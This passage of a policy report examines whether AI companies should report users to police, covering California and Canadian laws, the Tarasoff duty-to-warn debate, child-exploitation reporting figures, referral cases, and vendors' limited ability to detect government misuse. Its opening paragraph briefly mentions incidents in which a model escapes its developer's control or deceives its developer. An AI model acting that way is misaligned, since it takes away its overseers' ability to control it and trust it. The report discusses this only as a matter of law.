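California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

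Misuse by a user counts only if the result is catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon. A chatbot user's shooting of eight people would fall far below that threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI called for an update that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, but this requirement would also concern the model's behaviour more than the user's.

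Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service, so the alert goes to the user. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone.

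*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws of this type. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly include crisis procedures but differ in which products they cover. More may follow, since legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

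California also moved closer to regulating design in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 1119. The law will require operators to assess the risks to children before they release a product, according to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026). This requirement is closer to the original idea of human-rights-by-design than any of the reporting laws.

### Canada's Bill C-34

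Canada's proposals followed the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT months earlier without telling the police. Some politicians and commentators wanted to make telling the police compulsory in such cases, but Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is more cautious.

The bill published by the Parliament of Canada would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what a report should include and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. As in Article 18, the danger doesn't have to be imminent. But the bill doesn't require chatbot companies to make the reports the guidelines describe.

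The bill would require large chatbot services to publish a safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. They would also have to give the number of notifications, the police forces involved and the circumstances, though the public version would omit the circumstances. A company could therefore lawfully have no criteria, but it would have to say so publicly. The bill makes clear that companies need not search proactively for harmful content, although later regulations could require them to block uploads of child abuse material.

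If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, including themselves, the chatbot must also immediately interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. The consequences of a false positive are fairly mild, since someone who is venting about his brother would see a helpline number he doesn't need.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that such a crisis service could include the RCMP, and that police could review users' conversations. The bill's wording gives this limited support, because it directs the user to the service and doesn't require the company to send the conversation anywhere. The voluntary police guidelines support the objection better, because a company worried about a lawsuit or its reputation may treat them as a minimum.

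The bill could still change. By 5 December 2026 the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, not about police notifications.

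### Do regulators have a channel for alerts?

Compared with the police, regulators mostly lack a channel for receiving alerts about misuse. The table shows who receives reports under the main laws and Canada's bill.

| Law or bill | Recipient | Covers a user's misuse? | Covers a system's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse reporting law | NCMEC, then the police | Yes | No |
| US emergency exception | Police or another government body | Yes, but reporting is optional | No |
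| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Police or judicial authorities | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Market surveillance authorities or the AI Office | Only if it causes a serious incident | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Only in a catastrophe | Yes, if severe |
| California SB 243 | The user; yearly totals to the Office of Suicide Prevention | No, it covers suicidal users | No |
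| Canada's Bill C-34 | The RCMP, under guidelines; totals and circumstances to the commission | Yes, but reporting is optional | Partly, through safety plans |

The regulators in this table generally learn about failures or receive statistics, while the police and NCMEC receive individual cases of misuse. But in banking, FinCEN in the US and its Canadian counterpart take individual reports. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* criticizes the fact that no regulator in Canada had the power even to examine OpenAI's decision not to contact the police. Bill C-34 would let the commission see a company's criteria, but it wouldn't give it each case to assess.

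This gap may matter little when the threat is against a person, because a regulator can't send a patrol car and few would have staff ready to assess a case at night. It matters more when an organisation misuses a product, because the police may have no interest in an employer's illegal emotion detector, or may be the ones misusing the product. The invented face-search company had to name a police monitor in its contract because no law specified who should receive the alerts.

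In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, and nothing in that rule excludes vendors. But complaining is voluntary, and a vendor that complains about a customer invites questions about its own product. Police who use live face recognition in public under one of the Act's exceptions must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, but this rule relies on the police to report themselves.

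### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

The case for a legal duty to warn draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

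American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from each other. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. California later narrowed the duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

To extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies, a lawyer would argue that users confide in chatbots much as patients confide in therapists, and that the company may be the only one to learn of a plan. Sending an alert is also a small burden compared with the loss of a life. The argument is strongest after a company has banned someone for planning violence, because a reviewer has already judged the conversation serious. OpenAI faces lawsuits for not alerting anyone before Tumbler Ridge, but JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) notes that it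 is uncertain whether current law required the company to report.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Canadian law professor Robert Diab opposes a legal duty to report. He accepts that Canadian law already makes doctors report suspected child abuse and banks report suspicious transactions, but he argues that predicting violence from a chat is different. Health professionals struggle to do this even when they know a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons, while an AI company has only fragments of text. A company facing penalties would report ambiguous cases to protect itself, which would burden the police and discourage people from discussing painful feelings.

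Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass a reporting law but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

Diab is right that the company lacks context, but that is also a reason to share information. The police may know that a man owns guns and has had several crises, while the company may know that he has been describing an attack, and neither can see the full danger alone. Psychiatrists raised the objection about discouraging honest conversation in *Tarasoff*, and the majority decided that protecting the victim mattered more. The objection may be stronger for chatbots, because a rule for them would affect more than a billion people, most of whom have never threatened anyone.

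A company would also struggle to warn the victim, the most distinctive part of the duty, because it often won't know who the victim is or how to reach them. In practice, a duty to warn would become a duty to tell the police, who in Poddar's case already knew about the threat.

Some commentators suggest sending reports to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide which ones the police need to see. Diab compares this to Canada's financial intelligence agency. He thinks it would reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still be scanning private conversations and the assessors would still see only fragments. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental health professionals. But voluntary standards would still let the company decide what to report, which is what victims' families are complaining about.

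The number of innocent people reported to the police would depend on what triggers the duty to report. In the earlier worked example, the classifier flagged about 1.2 million people a week, nearly all of them innocent. If a court decided that the company "should have known" about everyone its software flagged, the police would receive all of those names. If the duty began only after two human reviews, the police would receive about 1,080 names a week, and roughly 120 of those people would be innocent.

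A narrow duty of this second kind, which applies once a trained reviewer has concluded that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person or place, seems the most defensible. But a company could avoid this duty by having nobody review its flags. Legislators could prevent that by requiring companies to look for threats and review them. In the US, such a requirement would again raise the problem of private companies acting as agents of the state. In Canada, it would raise a similar question under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the present, milder bill may affect.

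## What has happened when AI companies reported their users?

AI companies report many more users for suspected child exploitation than for planned violence. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the US clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and made just over 200 police referrals in the next three months. Companies regularly publish their child exploitation counts, but most of what the public knows about police referrals comes from a few cases that were covered in the press or went to court.

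### Why reports of child exploitation have risen

| Company and period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first half of 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Not given | 613 |
| Anthropic, second half of 2025 | Not given | 5,005 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 15,079 | Not given |

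OpenAI's reports of child exploitation rose about 80-fold in the first year, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The amount of content reported rose only 23-fold, because the average report covered 3.4 pieces of content in early 2024 and about one a year later. Much of the increase in reports therefore came from dividing the material into more reports, and it doesn't mean there was 80 times as much abuse.

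ChatGPT also had more users. In August 2025 Nick Turley, who runs it, said that weekly users had quadrupled in a year to about 700 million, which leaves roughly a sixfold increase in reported content per user. Some of this is probably better detection, because OpenAI told *Wired* that it had expanded its capacity to review reports in late 2024 and that more of its products now accepted images. The rest could be more abuse, but the counts don't distinguish the two. They also include some duplicates, since OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file and counts follow-up reports.

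OpenAI's reports rose by 69% between early 2025 and early 2026, and its weekly users rose by about 71% between August 2025 and September 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but reports per user may hardly have changed.

Changes in the law can also greatly increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after Congress required these reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the new law.

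Anthropic files fewer reports, but the number has grown quickly. About 84% of its reports in the first half of 2026 came from hash matching, and another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, an imminent risk to a child or similar dangers.

Google publishes its total number of reports to NCMEC but doesn't specify how many involve AI. Industry-wide figures are also hard to interpret. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI. Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of them after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. The other categories that NCMEC lists add up to about 330,000 reports, and in 133,000 of those NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford,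 points out that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons.

A high count can also include many poor reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. They include Amazon's AI division, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC noted that Amazon and xAI had improved by early 2026. The number of victims identified by investigators is closer to a measure of actual harm, and companies can't inflate it by filing more reports. Investigators identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material between 2023 and the end of 2025, which is certainly an undercount.

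### How often OpenAI refers users to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every six million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many involved a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter.

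The total works out at about 15 referrals a week, compared with about 1,080 people flagged each week in the earlier worked example, which had the same number of users. OpenAI may be missing most of the people who plan violence, there may be far fewer of them than the example assumed, or OpenAI may refer only the most alarming cases.

OpenAI also wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a Florida cyberstalking case and the other about a farmer in Brazil. But the farmer's case reached the local police in mid-June, before the quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200.

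Police also request data from OpenAI, though rarely in emergencies. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, so it now seems to contact the police about urgent threats far more often than the police contact OpenAI.

Anthropic doesn't publish a count of its police referrals, and Google doesn't seem to publish one for its chatbot either. Anthropic does publish the number of accounts it bans, which rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals, compared with 3% in the previous half-year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The reversals are of little help in estimating how often it wrongly reports users to the police.

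### A stalker in Florida

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a recent breakup. His messages soon turned to raping and murdering his former girlfriend and then killing himself, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, staff reviewed them, and the company reported him to the FBI. In May the FBI gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*.

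Officers went to check on the woman, who was 21. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was worried about his reaction. Since then he had kept contacting her from app-generated phone numbers, and she had saved screenshots of many threatening messages. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The court gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal felony conviction.

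This is the strongest public case for referring users to the police, because the police could compare the chat with evidence from the victim. The man was stalking the woman, whether or not he would ever have attacked her. He told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

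### The farmer in Brazil

The Brazilian case is harder to judge. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo told ChatGPT that he enjoyed seeing people suffer, and asked where his desire to kill came from and how toxic substances affect people. In one message he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, but that the person had refused because the victim was a child.

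OpenAI alerted the FBI to a farmer who had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son, and the FBI contacted the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case to the state police on 16 June, and they arrested him three days later as he left home. The police believed he planned to kill his son by 20 June, according to *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026).

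Officers searching his house found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. Brenno Andrade, who led the investigation, said afterwards that the search had confirmed everything the platform reported. The public evidence doesn't establish that much. The noose supports the suspicion that the farmer was suicidal, but the bottles would support a poisoning plot only if they contained poison, and in September investigators were still waiting for forensic results on the seized items. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's reporting, adds that the farmer denies wanting to hurt his son. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

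The farmer spent 54 days in custody. A court released him on 13 August because the police had taken too long to finish their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. As of late September, he still faced no charges.

His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. This is plausible, since the police file in Palm Beach County had the same gap, though it isn't clear who left the replies out there. The replies can change the meaning of a conversation by showing that a user was answering a question, continuing a story or responding to an attempt to calm him down. They would also show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him, which OpenAI might prefer the police not to see. A company that sends a conversation to the police should include both sides of the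 relevant passages.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The user told *The San Francisco Standard*, a local news site, that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him and he faced no charges, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

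Any employer would probably call the police about such a message, but the delay of more than three days is odd. If Anthropic's staff saw the message on Friday and thought an attack might be imminent, they waited too long. If they saw it only on Tuesday, they were slow to detect a threat against the company's own chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told the *Standard* that the safeguards process had worked "as intended", which doesn't explain the delay.

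A Florida case moved faster the next month. Early on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three chatbot conversations that had reached the police since August.

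The woman said that she used AI like a diary, and the sheriff responded that users "are never truly anonymous". Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A threat in a paper diary would hardly qualify, but a message to Claude might, partly because Anthropic's staff can read it. The company's monitoring could therefore help turn a private statement into a crime. The case for checking whether she was dangerous is strong whether or not her message was a crime, but a visit from deputies doesn't have to lead to a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison.

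Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". The policy doesn't specify when the company will make a referral, and Brinsa found no published threshold for either case.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

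OpenAI's software had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some recommended a referral, but company leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the threshold for a referral then required. She added that the company had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use its products responsibly.

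By the time of the letter, OpenAI had replaced that threshold with its more flexible criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under these criteria. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria with experts "several months ago", so it may have changed them before the shooting. If so, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence and might have found this one in time. She doesn't mention any such review, which would have required OpenAI to keep banned users' conversations for months. Privacy regulators dislike that kind of storage, but a short retention period for the most serious bans seems easy to defend.

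Banning the account didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the police released the shooter's name. A ban without a referral can therefore be the worst option for safety, because it alerts a dangerous user and may stop the company from seeing what that person does next, while nobody else learns of the danger.

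It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that it later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to take those concerns more seriously, or it might have led only to another visit in the summer of 2025.

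The decision was harder than it looks now that everyone knows which account mattered. Suppose that OpenAI banned 2,000 accounts for violent content that month, and that 50 of them looked about as worrying as this one. Referring all 50 would have meant sending the police after 49 people who never attacked anyone. Many people would accept that for a chance to save eight lives, but fewer would if all 2,000 accounts had looked as worrying. OpenAI hasn't published how many did, so outsiders can't judge whether its old threshold was unreasonable or whether its new one is better. Employees did recommend referring this account, which is some evidence that it stood out.

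The shooting prompted Bill C-34 and has probably also affected how OpenAI's reviewers and leaders weigh missed reports against wrongful ones. They have seen what can happen when they don't report a user, but a person wrongly reported to the police rarely makes national news.

### What is missing from the public cases

The public hears mainly about referrals that end in an arrest, because arrests produce court records and press releases. When officers visit someone, find nothing and leave, there may be no public record. The San Francisco case is unusual because the user talked to a newspaper. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in one quarter, so the few known cases can't be used to estimate how many referrals are mistaken.

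It isn't obvious what counts as a mistaken referral. If the farmer never meant to hurt his son but was about to kill himself, OpenAI was wrong about the murder but right that somebody was in danger. A person can also make a sincere threat and abandon it within days. It would help to separate cases in which the police found evidence of preparation outside the chat, a person in crisis but no plot, or neither.

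Counting the attacks that referrals prevented is harder still, because an arrest removes the chance to see what the person would have done. The best available method would be to compare users just above the referral threshold with users just below it. If those below it later commit violence fairly often, the threshold is probably too high, but if almost none do, most of the similar people above it were probably harmless too. Someone would have to search police records for the names of people OpenAI decided not to report, which is itself a serious intrusion. A trusted outside body could do this once, on a limited sample, and publish only the totals.

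虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Palm Beach County case, raises the concern that people who need help will censor themselves. Nobody knows what users have stopped telling chatbots. The article also notes that OpenAI, which treats self-harm differently from threats to others, doesn't report self-harm to the police. That distinction works poorly for someone like the farmer, who wrote about killing both his son and himself. A suicidal parent who has had a frightening thought about a child might now say nothing, and the chatbot would then have no reason to suggest a crisis line.

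### What OpenAI's safety report would need to contain

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, give anonymised examples, describe changes in policy and include "relevant data". It hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures, as Rijo points out, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

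The most useful addition would be the number of people, rather than messages, at each stage, from automated flags to human reviews, in-depth investigations, bans and referrals. OpenAI should also give these figures for earlier periods, including June 2025. Readers could then see how much difference the new criteria made and how many accounts resembled the Tumbler Ridge one. A breakdown by country would also help, though OpenAI should group countries with few cases to avoid identifying anyone.

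The report should also give the outcome of every referral, including how many led to no action, a welfare check, an arrest, a charge or a conviction, and how many people the police cleared. OpenAI can't produce these figures alone. The German figures on NCMEC's reports exist because the police there counted what they received. OpenAI could ask each police force to return a short form after a few months, and publish the share of forces that did. It should also say whether it restores the accounts of people the police cleared, since Google refused to do so for the two fathers it had wrongly reported.

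The time from a user's message to the referral also matters, as does the time from the flag to the first human review. A median of two hours would fit a policy about imminent danger, while a median of four days would suggest that OpenAI needs more reviewers or a different policy.

Missed threats are the hardest to measure. OpenAI could ask a separate team to recheck a random sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed, but the sample would have to be very large. If the team rechecked 10,000 and found no real threats, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 dismissed flags were real. In the worked example, the first reviewers dismiss nearly 1.2 million flags a week, so they could still be missing about 360 real threats a week, three times as many as the example assumes. Drawing more of the sample from the highest-scoring flags would help. OpenAI could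 also review the accounts of users who later turn up in the news for an attack, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, and publish how many of them its systems had flagged.

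## Can a vendor detect abuse by governments and by customers it cannot see?

The publicly known police referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic involve people who used the companies' own chatbots. But human-rights-by-design began as a response to abuse by governments, such as national censorship using Netsweeper's filter. A government can refuse to let the vendor observe what it does, and it often controls the police who would receive the alert.

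### NSO Group's customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone and reads its messages. It sells Pegasus only to governments. According to a company statement, each customer must agree to use the product only against crime and terrorism, and must "immediately notify NSO of any potential misuse". The company can then suspend or end the service. The *NSO Transparency Report* adds that the company vets customers before a sale and investigates suspected misuse afterwards.

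The promise to notify depends on customers reporting themselves, which a security agency that hacks a journalist's phone on a minister's orders is unlikely to do. NSO has said that it doesn't operate the systems it sells and can't see data on its customers' targets, although customers must hand over such information during an investigation. Someone else therefore usually has to complain first. In court, WhatsApp's lawyers disputed NSO's account of its role, arguing that a customer does little more than enter a phone number and that NSO's system does the rest. NSO has also long said that Pegasus can't target phones with US numbers. If that is true, the company was able to build limits on targets into the product when it had a strong enough reason.

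NSO appears to cut off some customers. It reported suspending or terminating six government customers in 2022 and 2023. For 2024 it reported three investigations. One ended with NSO dropping the customer and another with human rights training and closer monitoring, but NSO didn't give the outcome of the third. It also said it had turned down more than $20 million in new business over human rights concerns. It named none of these customers, so outsiders can't check whether it acted on the worst cases. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) pointed out in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* that NSO's next report had no such figures. NSO published that report while trying to enter the US market.

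Outsiders found the best-known abuses. In February 2025, Amnesty International found that NSO's Pegasus spyware had been used against two Serbian journalists, Amnesty's third such finding in Serbia in two years, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Researchers have also linked Pegasus to the surveillance of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered by Saudi agents in 2018. NSO denies that its technology was connected to the killing.

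One important discovery came from another company's security monitoring. In 2019 WhatsApp noticed an attack on about 1,400 of its users, traced it to NSO and sued. Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”* (2025) welcomed the resulting award of more than $167 million in damages. A judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. WhatsApp could detect the attack because it passed through WhatsApp's servers. It also had a strong reason to publicise the abuse, since the victims were its users and the attackers were not its customers.

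### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to SC Media, the agency had built a system that could analyse millions of Palestinians' calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

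Microsoft had already examined its work for the Israeli military that spring, after reporting by the Associated Press. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. When the Guardian's story appeared, Microsoft ordered a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

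On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he explains that the reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

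Outsiders therefore found this abuse too. Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft's spring review had also relied on internal records but ended very differently. The most likely explanation is that the Guardian's allegation was more specific. Reviewers who know they are looking for an archive of phone calls in a Dutch data centre can check that data centre's storage bills.

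Microsoft already measures storage and AI use for billing, so it could flag any military or police customer that rapidly increases its storage while buying large amounts of speech transcription. But an army archiving its own training videos might show a similar pattern. To tell the difference, a reviewer would have to ask the customer, who might lie, or open the files, which Microsoft had promised not to do. The flag would therefore be useful mainly as a reason for Microsoft to ask questions before the press did.

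Microsoft's response also came late. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. EFF called Microsoft's decision a positive step and complained that Amazon hadn't acknowledged its request for information. Microsoft stopped supplying the services, as it should under the UN Guiding Principles, but the surveillance may well have continued.

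### A Chinese police campaign on ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user wanted to spread hostile comments about her and to send Japanese politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

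OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The company banned the account and searched the internet for traces of the campaign. It found the status report's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when asked about the accusation, said she saw no basis for it.

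Of the three cases, this one best supports detection by the vendor. The model refused the first request, and OpenAI's investigators identified the campaign from the user's conversations. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the account, which is what a company hoping to copy the method would most want to know. A classifier may have flagged the refused request, or an outsider may have sent a tip. For a Russian operation in the same report, OpenAI credits a lead from Meta.

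OpenAI also depended on luck. None of the campaign material it found online seems to have come from ChatGPT. The user's status reports described 300 operators in one province and experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run on local computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm these claims. If they are accurate, it learned about a large operation only because one official used a foreign chatbot to edit status reports. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, described the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

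The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

OpenAI could not usefully refer this user to the local police, because they seem to have been the user's colleagues. It published its findings instead, which alerted the targets, other platforms and foreign governments at once. Publication works well against a covert campaign because exposure makes the fake accounts less convincing, but it would be a terrible way to respond to a farmer in Brazil who might be suicidal.

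This case is a warning to anyone designing a reporting system, because a government that wants to silence critics can abuse a complaints channel as readily as a filter. The user claimed that the operation had filed thousands of complaints with X about a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, to get his account restricted. X had restricted it by late November, although OpenAI couldn't establish why. The user also described officials forging American court documents to persuade a platform to remove content.

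### Keeping control after the sale

When Netsweeper or NSO installs software on a customer's own machines, it loses much of its ability to see or stop abuse. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, the State Department's export guidance suggests delivering the product through the cloud, using licence keys that expire, and disabling the product after a credible complaint. These measures give the vendor very different amounts of control.

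| Method | What the vendor can see | How fast it can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Product runs on the vendor's servers | Each request, or at least how many there are | Within minutes |
| Copy on the customer's premises, with an expiring key | Only what the customer sends, for instance at renewal | When the key runs out |
| Copy on the customer's premises, with remote disabling | Only what the customer or a complainant sends | Within minutes, if the copy is connected |
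| Permanent copy with no connection | Nothing | Never |

With cloud access, the face-search company in the earlier example could count searches itself instead of trusting the police to send a log.

A licence key is a signed file with an end date, after which the software stops working unless the vendor has issued a new key. This doesn't require a live connection, and the vendor can ask for usage records at each renewal. If a vendor learns of abuse at a random moment, a customer with a one-year key can keep using the software for another six months on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key. Shorter keys give the vendor more control, but they also make it more likely that a lost email or a billing dispute will shut down a police system during an emergency.

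Disabling a product after a complaint is the least targeted of these methods. Acting before the investigation ends, as the State Department's draft advised, spares victims months of delay. But the campaign against Hui Bo suggests that hostile people could exploit this approach if they know that complaints trigger a shutdown. A vendor could reduce the risk by disabling only the function in dispute. Microsoft did something similar when it cut off particular subscriptions but kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

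Governments have legitimate reasons to resist this monitoring. A foreign company that received a list of the faces detectives have searched for would learn whom they suspect, and its own government might then demand the list. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities require American providers to produce data they store abroad.

Governments also worry about depending on a company that can cut off their service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court as a whole. The court nevertheless decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. A defence ministry that read those reports would probably hesitate to let a foreign vendor control access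 to its intelligence systems.

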